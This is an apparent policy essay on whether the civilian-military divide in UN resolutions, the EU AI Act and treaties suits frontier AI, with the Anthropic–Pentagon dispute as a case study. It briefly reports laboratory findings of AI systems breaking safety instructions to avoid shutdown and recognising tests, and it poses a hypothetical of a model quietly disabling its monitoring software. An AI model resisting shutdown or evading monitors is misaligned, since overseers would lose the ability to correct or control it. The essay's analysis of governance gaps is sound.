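# Whether civilian versus military is the right boundary for governing frontier AI risk

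## Where AI rules now separate civilian from military

Many national laws, treaties and resolutions of international bodies on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to civilian AI, and leave AI for armed forces to a separate forum or to none. A rule that treats AI differently according to whether it is civilian or military draws a civil-military line. A clause that excludes military or national-security AI from a rule is a military exemption. The division causes little trouble for many kinds of AI, because systems such as a bank's loan-scoring software and a missile's guidance system have different makers and users and cause harm in different ways. The division is less obviously suited to frontier AI.

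Frontier AI means the general-purpose AI models that are the most capable at a given time and could pose serious risks to public safety. Familiar examples are the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can write software, sort through intelligence reports and answer questions about virology. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines a frontier system as one at least as capable as the most advanced models of the day. Under that definition, last year's frontier model may no longer qualify.

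Very few organisations can train a frontier model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the United Nations set up, reported that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. It also reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

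Three catastrophic risks are at issue. Misalignment is the risk that an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and operators did not intend, and that in the worst case they cannot stop it. Help with biological weapons is the risk that a model gives someone the missing knowledge or guidance they need to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. Accidents are system failures or operator mistakes that cause great harm nobody intended, without the system pursuing an aim of its own. These definitions apply to civilian and military users alike, but it takes evidence to establish whether the risks differ in practice between a company and an army.

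### The line before AI

People who propose an international AI agency usually model it on an existing agency, and the two most popular choices both separate civilian from military activities.

Civil aviation has a similar boundary. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, created the body that sets worldwide safety standards for aircraft, airports and crews. Under Article 3, the convention is "applicable only to civil aircraft" and not to state aircraft, which include those used in military, customs and police services. However, when governments write rules for their own state aircraft, they undertake to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft", since a fighter and an airliner can collide.

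The other model is nuclear energy, where inspectors check civilian material to find out whether any has been diverted to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of the atom and checks that its help does not serve a military purpose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons pledge not to acquire them and let the agency's inspectors account for their nuclear material. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) to accept the same inspections.

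International aviation rules stop at the line between civilian and military use, while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that civilian nuclear programmes aren't used to make weapons. A proposal for AI can follow either model. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization for civilian AI only, drawing on the international bodies for aviation and shipping. It would certify countries, rather than companies, for the quality of their AI oversight. The same year, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed inspections above a threshold of capability or computing power, but didn't say whether military projects would be included.

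### Two tracks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly first took up military AI in 2024, after passing several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Until then, governments had discussed military AI in smaller groups outside the UN.

The result was resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). It covers the "whole life cycle" of AI capabilities applied in the military domain, from before the design stage through development, testing, sale and use to decommissioning, but it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". The Assembly listed arms-control dangers: an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of the technology to armed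 groups. States asked for safeguards for human judgment and control over the use of force.

Eight months later the Assembly did the reverse and excluded military AI. Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), created the Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and the exclusion became firmer with each draft.

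The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation in which states had promised to set up the Panel and the Dialogue. It did not expressly limit either body. In the third revision, negotiators applied the phrase to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" non-military AI and "does not touch the development or use" of AI for military purposes. This statement did not cover the future work of the two bodies. The fourth revision changed "focuses on" to "limited to" and extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The General Assembly kept this wording almost to the letter and adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025.

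The non-military limit is in the preamble. In the operative paragraphs, the UN General Assembly asked the Panel to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI without repeating that limit, and put human oversight and the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems on the Dialogue's agenda. The same three adjectives appear in the military resolution. The Assembly also left open the option to reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during the session that opens in September 2027.

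For frontier AI, the two scope clauses overlap. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for sale to anyone, and an army later buys access. Resolution 79/239 covers the whole life cycle of capabilities "applied in the military domain", so on a literal reading it includes the training. Resolution 79/325 excludes AI "for military purposes", but the company had no such purpose when it trained the model, so the Panel may study the same training run, though not the army's later use of the model. Resolutions of this kind determine what UN bodies may work on, even though they do not bind states and nobody will litigate the overlap.

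In December 2025 the Assembly returned to military AI with resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. Bruun and colleagues give the vote as 167 in favour and 5 against, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the text in November by almost the same margin, with the United States and Russia also opposed.

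They opposed a modest plan. States agreed to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, due in June 2026 and open to companies and researchers too, and asked for what UNODA describes as a written factual summary afterwards. The first Global Dialogue was held in the same city on 6 and 7 July, under a mandate that excluded military AI. Talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on in Geneva for more than a decade, are a separate track.

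Bruun and colleagues call this a "clear separation" within the UN. It lets a government support work on one side and resist it on the other, as Russia has done. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported 47 abstentions and objections from the United States and the European Union. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gave 42 abstentions. The draft again concerns only non-military AI, and it still needed a vote of the full Assembly in December.

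The United States has resisted both the civilian and military tracks. It voted against resolution 80/58, stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, and told the Security Council that centralised global governance would stifle innovation. The civil-military line is therefore only part of the reason UN work has so little influence on frontier AI. Another part is that the United States, where much of this AI originates, opposes that work.

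### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest of Europe's binding AI laws. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold, supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether or not the system was modified first, and whether a ministry or a private contractor is doing the work.

Because the exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for military purposes, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays under the Act, and a military system comes under it once it is put to civilian use. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify said in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that even brief civilian use is enough. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objected that the Act then applies too late, because regulators can no longer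 fully reconstruct how the developer collected the data or trained the model. Gambula answered that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards may well catch an unreliable product, but this exchange gives less reason to think they would catch a misaligned one, which neither man was discussing.

The exemption cuts into the part of EU law that deals most directly with catastrophe. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties under the Act, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. As Bruun and colleagues explain, developers who follow the code assess four risks by default:

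- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer control, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation.

Misalignment and help with biological weapons are both on that list. A company that sells its model to the public in Europe owes these duties even if an army is among its customers. But a system that the army builds around the model for its exclusive use falls outside the Act, and a model made for a defence ministry and never offered to anyone else would in practice fall outside it too.

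EU policy has begun to combine civilian and military AI, which EU law keeps separate. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 named defence as one of 11 flagship sectors for adopting AI. Bruun and colleagues describe this as a departure from the EU's usual separation of the two. The EU also funds military AI research through the European Defence Fund, including an €18 million project on AI that adapts to military settings where data are scarce. According to Besliu, no single EU institution has the authority to track such systems after the funding ends.

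The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and larger than it, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 exempts defence more completely than national security. A country "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the country's own democratic institutions. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of this Convention", with no such condition. The organisation's 1949 founding statute excludes national defence from its remit in nearly the same words, so the defence exemption reflects that limit rather than a finding about the dangers of AI.

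### What the Scientific Panel left out

The UN's wording narrowed what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered in its first, preliminary report, published in July 2026. In a short section on its mandate, the Panel quoted the limit in resolution 79/325 and stated that it had not addressed military applications or lethal autonomous weapons. It wrote that risks from the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies also fall outside its mandate "to the extent that they concern military domain".

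The Assembly had not mentioned chemistry or biology. The Panel drew that conclusion itself, and it leaves part of one of the three catastrophic risks outside the Panel's scope. Elsewhere in the report, the Panel discusses non-state actors who might use AI to make a biological weapon. It found that AI is progressively lowering the expertise they need, and that the real extent of the danger remains poorly understood. A government laboratory with the same model and the same intention is outside its scope. Yet much of the evidence would be identical in the two cases, because a test of the information a model can provide about pathogens gives the same result whoever runs it.

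The Panel did not separate civilian from military AI in its findings on misalignment. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that the leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said when the United Nations (2026) released the report that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause a catastrophe, either on its own or because someone with bad intentions uses it to cause one. These findings concern general-purpose models, so they are as relevant to an army that runs one as to a hospital, but the Panel cannot examine military use. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 under the same mandate.

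### The October 2026 initiative

The UN's newest effort addresses military AI. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June 2026. On 20 October, UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced that a forum within the centre would start on 22 October and bring together governments, companies and researchers to work on military AI. A series of summits on responsible military AI has run outside the UN since 2023, so ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, somewhat overstates the forum's novelty by calling it the first international forum of its kind. The centre's backing is unusual, however. Geiss said it had received money from all five major nuclear powers, including the two that voted against resolution 80/58.

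He was vague about what the forum would do, but the plans he described include voluntary guidelines for companies whose products end up in military hands, and work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. He acknowledged that it is hard to tell how close machines are to acting outside human control, or at what point people "actually really" lose control as AI spreads through early warning and reconnaissance.

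The centre's remit extends beyond military AI. UNIDIR says it also covers weapons of mass destruction and the problems of dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes. UNIDIR also states that "no single forum" now covers the security implications of AI comprehensively and continuously. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads its technology programme, gave a practical reason for working across the civilian-military line: many of the best methods for testing AI and managing its risks are emerging outside the security world, among people who rarely deal with soldiers or arms controllers. But UNIDIR can only study, convene and advise, with no power to inspect a model or make anyone fix it. Geiss said in the same interview that a single, unified framework is not the goal.

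The civilian and military tracks use "loss of control" differently. In the EU's code of practice, it means that developers cannot shut down a model. In the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, which summarised the views of states and others, it mostly refers to people ceding decisions about the use of force to machines. Developers could lose the ability to shut down a model without any weapon being involved.

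When a model quietly switches off the software monitoring it, the forums and rules that apply depend on where this happens. If it happens at the company that made the model, the Scientific Panel can study the case, the Global Dialogue can discuss it, and in Europe the company may have to answer for it under the AI Act. If it happens on a defence ministry's network, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can take up the case, and the ministry's system is exempt from the Act. The military forums may take it up, but they were set up chiefly to address weapons, escalation and the laws of war, and they have no authority over the company where the fault began. It is therefore unclear which forum covers a risk that arises in both civilian and military settings.

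## Three meanings of "military AI": who built it, who uses it, what it is for

Anyone applying a military exemption has to decide which AI is military, and there are three common tests. Under a builder test, an AI system is military if a defence ministry made it or directed the work. Under a user test, it is military if armed forces operate it. Under a purpose test, it is military if it does a military job, so a system that guides missiles counts and one that diagnoses patients does not, whoever made or runs it. All three tests classify a missile's guidance system as military, because a ministry orders it, armed forces use it and it has no other purpose. The tests often give different results for frontier AI, because companies build it to do almost any job for almost any customer.

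The tests can also be applied at different times. The builder is known before training starts, and the user is known when someone buys or installs the model. The purpose can change from one request to the next. An officer might use the same chatbot to draft a leave form and then to compare bombing routes.

Even careful proposals mix the tests. In a footnote, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) counts AI as civilian unless it was "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive work like that of armies and spy agencies. That is mainly a builder test. The main text on the same page bases the distinction on "the application context of the technology", which is closer to a purpose test. If an air force uses a commercial model to choose targets, the model is civilian under the footnote, because no state directed its training, but military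 under the main text.

The footnote fits the proposed certification scheme better. Since companies do most frontier development, a builder test would cover nearly every frontier model, including models that armies later buy. Under a purpose test, the scheme would cover a model while a bank used it and stop covering it when an army did.

### Which operations are military

A user test is harder to apply than it looks. Governments know who their soldiers are, but soldiers do different jobs in different countries. In a 2025 road map for policy on military AI, UNIDIR found no universal definition of the military domain. In some countries, armed forces help the police, guard borders, fight organised crime and deliver medical supplies to rural areas. In others, they do little except prepare for combat, mostly abroad, and separate agencies handle security at home.

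The road map sorts military operations into four groups: armed conflict; other operations that require force, such as fighting pirates; support for national security, such as protecting borders and power stations; and assistance, such as disaster relief and search and rescue. Whether a counter-insurgency campaign meets the legal definition of armed conflict depends on how violent it becomes. Under a user test, a model that finds flood survivors in drone footage is military when the army uses it for a rescue and civilian when the fire service does.

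For office work, UNIDIR defines the military domain by who uses the software. It includes recruitment, medical and finance software whenever armed forces use it, arguing that an army cannot mobilise without such systems and that an enemy may attack them as readily as targets at the front.

UNIDIR argues that governments should accept these differences so that no state is left out of the discussion. That is sensible for a forum, where a broad definition does little harm. It works less well for a rule that imposes duties, because a government could remove a system from civilian oversight by giving soldiers the job it is used for.

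### Purpose tests in weapons law

Treaty negotiators have written purpose tests before. The best known, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, is in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. They also include military purposes that do not rely on poisoning people as a method of warfare.

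The criterion therefore judges an activity by its purpose, not by whether the actor is civilian or military. It allows an army to store toxic rocket fuel but forbids a private group from making nerve gas to attack commuters, and states that join the convention must outlaw the latter in their own criminal law. It also separates uses of the same substance, so police may use tear gas against rioters but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare.

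This approach covers things nobody has invented yet, which would also help with AI. The Novichok nerve agents were chemical weapons under the criterion long before 2019, when the member states added them to the convention's lists of chemicals for declaration and inspection. The criterion is hard to apply to AI because it relies on "types and quantities", which give inspectors physical evidence of intent. A waterworks can explain why it has tonnes of chlorine, and no country may hold more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for permitted purposes. Frontier models provide no equivalent evidence, since a single copy can handle both payroll and targeting, and making another copy costs almost nothing.

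A purpose test in nuclear law works in the opposite direction and can exempt military material from inspection. INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's model for inspection agreements with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under its paragraph 14, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military activity other than making explosives. The usual example is submarine reactor fuel. Australia and Brazil both plan nuclear-powered submarines and have discussed such arrangements with the IAEA.

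The state must first tell the agency about the activity and confirm that the material will not go into weapons and that its use will not break an earlier promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. The state and the agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will be suspended. During that time, the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The agency's consent "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

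So even in the strictest inspection system, outsiders have to rely on what the state tells them about activity on the military side, though they know how much material is there. The EU's AI Act likewise takes effect when a military system moves to civilian use, but it requires no similar count of exempt systems, and nobody has to tell a regulator that one exists.

### Four hard cases

Each of the four systems below starts from a commercial frontier model.

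| System | Builder test | User test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a defence ministry's classified network | Civilian | Military | Varies with the task |
| Chatbot that a civilian intelligence agency uses to summarise reports | Civilian | Civilian, unless the rule groups spies with soldiers | National security, which only some rules exempt |
| Model that a contractor trains further for a defence ministry | Unclear: the original company or the contractor could be the builder | Military once the ministry runs it | Military |
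| Model that police use to search camera footage | Civilian | Civilian, unless soldiers do the policing | Law enforcement |

A model built for national security can also be offered to civilian parts of government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts too. Civilian use would take Claude Gov outside the EU AI Act's exemption, which covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

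Whether a rule covers intelligence agencies can depend on small differences in wording. The AI Act exempts national security as well as defence, so it doesn't cover a spy agency's chatbot. The resolution behind the UN's Scientific Panel excludes only military AI, so the Panel could arguably study the same chatbot if the agency is a civilian one. The user test can also classify identical software differently at two agencies. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA, a civilian agency, both began using Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026.

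Contractors make the builder hard to identify. A contractor may fine-tune a commercial model, which means training it further on the contractor's own data for a narrower job. The result gets most of its abilities from the original developer and its military use from the contractor. A contractor may also use the model only as a tool. One of the Pentagon's bans on Claude excluded it from national security systems, but Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told a court a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for such a system.

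Existing laws differ in how they classify the police. The Chicago Convention on aviation puts police aircraft in the same class as military ones, while the AI Act covers police AI and classes many of its uses as high-risk. Classification is also difficult when a military body watches civilians at home. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect on people in the United States, and argued that existing law does not protect people from AI tools that analyse it. This surveillance is military under a user test but looks more like policing under a purpose test.

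### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute that reached the courts in March 2026 shows who decides a model's purpose in practice. Anthropic had sold Claude to the Pentagon on terms that allowed much military work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The terms had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not object to these bans at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

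In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to officials that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A company that has tested its own model is in a good position to raise the first objection, which is about accidents, but it has no special authority on the second, which is a political judgment about the law.

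NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who had the right to decide. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court, put the government's case well. It argued that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public.

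Anthropic had given the government some grounds for this worry. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, the company proposed in December 2025 that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic offered this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation would have had to ask a supplier for permission.

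On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces, while the second treated it as essential to them. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

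The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies including the treasury, the securities regulator and the veterans' department then stopped using Claude, so a dispute over two military and surveillance uses ended much civilian use of the model. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that they were "very close here".

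Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. The California case concerned a law that Congress wrote to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging or subverting military computer systems. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process, and had no real evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She also accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

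The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend that designation during the case, citing an active military conflict. On 25 September, two of the three judges ruled for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its systems as a national security risk. They held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

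Critics think the majority read the law too broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

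Both courts were deciding questions of procurement and constitutional law, not whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous warfare. But the evidence shows that the builder has little control over what a model is used for after delivery. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its two bans. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon has installed it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

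The builder's influence comes earlier, during training. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but they argued that Anthropic could secretly change a future model's behaviour before delivery to reflect its own moral and political views. Lin found no evidence that it would, but the argument is technically sound, because what a civilian company does in training can shape how a military system behaves. Training can also introduce faults that nobody intended, and a purpose test based only on the Pentagon's use of the model would not cover that stage.

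Builders also misjudge what their models are being used for. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency to allow uses that suited the agency's mission. The company had to learn who the customer was and what it did before it could tell that the requests were legitimate. The health agency cooperated, but a defence ministry may refuse to explain its work, and may have good reasons for secrecy.

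The government's "all lawful uses" standard settles who is accountable, but a use can be lawful and still exceed what the model can do reliably. A company's refusal to allow such uses cannot prevent them for long. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks collapsed. Even if the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, the Pentagon will remain free to buy from a company that sets no such conditions.

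## Whether an outsider could tell civilian from military AI

The builder, user and purpose tests all depend on facts that a government can keep secret. Unlike the parties to a domestic contract dispute, rival states have no judge who can order them to produce documents, so each will want to check for itself that the others are complying with an agreement. A civil-military line gives a government two ways to cheat. If the agreement covers only civilian AI, a government can keep inspectors out by calling a civilian project military. If the agreement limits military AI, a government can hide a military project inside a civilian one.

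### Detection and disclosure

Nearly every weapon has some civilian counterpart, yet states have agreed to limit missiles, warships and nuclear material. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties of a technology to try to explain why states succeed in limiting some dual-use technologies and fail with others.

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them in different patterns, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, satellite images are not enough and inspectors have to get closer.

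Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is built into both military and civilian activity. It determines how much inspectors learn beyond what they need to verify. An inspector who examines one type of military drone may find a weakness that other drones share, and may also see other equipment in the hangar. In a civilian factory, an inspector may learn trade secrets.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
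|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since 1970 | Close inspection needed, but states can tolerate it: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Inspection is risky, but states need little of it: warships, aircraft | Close inspection needed, and states refuse it: satellites since 1970, cyber weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons show how a technology can end up there. Early satellites did few jobs, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from possible weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. In the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces and businesses also came to rely on satellites.

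When the superpowers began talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States replied that the shuttle was civilian, but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that the information inspectors would gain could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

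Bad relations between the superpowers do not fully explain this, because the same two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979 and another on shorter-range missiles, with detailed inspections, in 1987.

The wider evidence is suggestive but limited. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 periods strongly supported their theory, but only five periods fall in the dead zone. One is motor vehicles, for which they list no attempt at an agreement. Another is modern biotechnology, where states agreed on a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention, but without any means of verifying compliance.

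### Four stages of a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. All of today's frontier models are foundation models. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the idea of distinguishability to each stage of a foundation model's life cycle.

| Stage | Hickey's rating of distinguishability | Main reason |
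|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data: low. Algorithms: very low. Computing power: low to medium | The same ingredients serve civilian and military models |
| Capabilities | Falls as models become more general, more skilled in sensitive fields or harder to assess | The same skills are useful to companies and armies |
| Use cases | Hardware: high. Software and the information environment: medium | Weapons are specialised, and software is easy to repurpose |
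| Deployment | Rises if civilian and military systems specialise, and falls if civilian progress carries over | Depends on how far armed forces use the same models |

Hickey thinks computing power is the most promising input for telling civilian from military AI. Large training runs use so much electricity and cooling that satellites and sensors can detect them. He also expects battlefield systems to run on older, tougher chips than those in data centres. But an army that wants to analyse satellite images or design weapons can use the same chips as a company. It is hard to infer a model's purpose from its initial training data, because developers start with a broad range of material, much of it from the internet. The smaller fine-tuning datasets are more revealing. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a model on pictures of missile launchers probably has a military customer.

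Capabilities are harder to sort into civilian and military. Hickey gives the example of a model trained for medical diagnosis that could also help battlefield medics decide whom to treat first. Long-term planning is useful in both business and war. Armed forces also test their models in secret, so outsiders cannot be sure what those models can do.

The line between civilian and military AI is clearest when someone connects a model to a weapon. Hickey points to Aegis, an American missile defence system whose older, narrower AI can handle only certain missiles. That limit helped the United States persuade Russia in 2009 that the system was aimed at Iran. Even here, inspectors would find the weapon easier to check than the model inside it, because the owner can change the software after they leave.

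AI models could help or hinder states in finding out about each other. They make it easier to fake evidence, but they also help analysts search satellite images for signs of military activity.

For deployment, Hickey suggests comparing rates of civilian and military progress. If a 10% improvement in civilian models brings a 10% improvement in military ability, civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart. In 2024 he thought the ratio of military to civilian improvement was low because armed forces had barely begun to use foundation models. That judgment is already out of date. The Pentagon had its own versions of Claude by March 2025, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes armed forces relying more and more on commercial cloud computing and foundation models.

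Hickey's ratings are one analyst's judgments rather than measurements. They suggest that a civil-military line is easiest to check on finished weapons, where the model is only one component, and hardest to check during training, when a frontier model acquires most of its abilities and faults.

### Proposals to make the line visible

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. In 2023 they suggested that states might do better to regulate how others use AI than which AI they have. They acknowledged that states could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when a drone crosses a border, but it is a poor way to deal with an engineered pandemic.

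Vaynman and Volpe went further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, where they call proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed. States let nuclear inspectors in because a power station reveals little about the rest of their armed forces. Inspectors of AI models would probably need to see algorithms, training data and how the owner uses the model, which could expose much more. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to blur the line between civilian and military uses of other technologies. For example, a warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so it could pass for a cargo ship.

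They propose that states deliberately create the missing differences. A "cartel" of leading governments and companies would require military AI to carry digital watermarks, run on distinct hardware or explain its decisions in ways that civilian AI need not. They see rockets as an encouraging precedent. In the early 1960s, American intelligence had trouble telling Soviet missiles from space launchers because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the 1970s the missiles were in underground silos while the space rockets were still on open pads, which largely solved the problem.

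The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the superpowers put missiles in silos to protect them from attack, and this only happened to make them easier to identify. Armed forces buy commercial AI because it is good and already exists, so they would lose something by switching to a separate military version. A watermark would identify only declared systems, since a government with something to hide would leave it off. The cartel would also audit military AI to catch such cheating, but audits bring back the problem of disclosure. Vaynman and Volpe accept that the scheme could work only if secret cheating brought a small and short-lived advantage.

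Two other contributors to the collection are more hopeful about checking AI, but their proposals don't require an inspector to decide whether a project is military. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that states could verify AI development without intrusive inspections by tracking computing power and energy use. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubts that signals visible from outside could show whether computing power serves a civilian or a military purpose, but he thinks states could still account for most computing power.

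### An inspector at a data centre

Suppose an agreement allows a foreign inspector into a large data centre. She can count the chips, measure the electricity they draw and perhaps estimate the size of a training run. The table lists three other kinds of evidence that she would need the owner's help to obtain.

| Evidence | What it shows about scale or capability | What it shows about military purpose |
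|---|---|---|
| Power drawn by the building | Rough limit on computing power | Nothing |
| Number and type of chips | Limit on the size of a training run | Very little |
| Current drawn by each chip | Whether the chip is training a model or running one | Nothing |
| Size of the training run | Rough guide to the model's abilities | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning data | Which special skills the developer wanted | Sometimes a great deal |
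| Users and their requests | Little | The most direct evidence |
| Tests of the finished model | The most direct evidence | Little, since many skills serve both sides |

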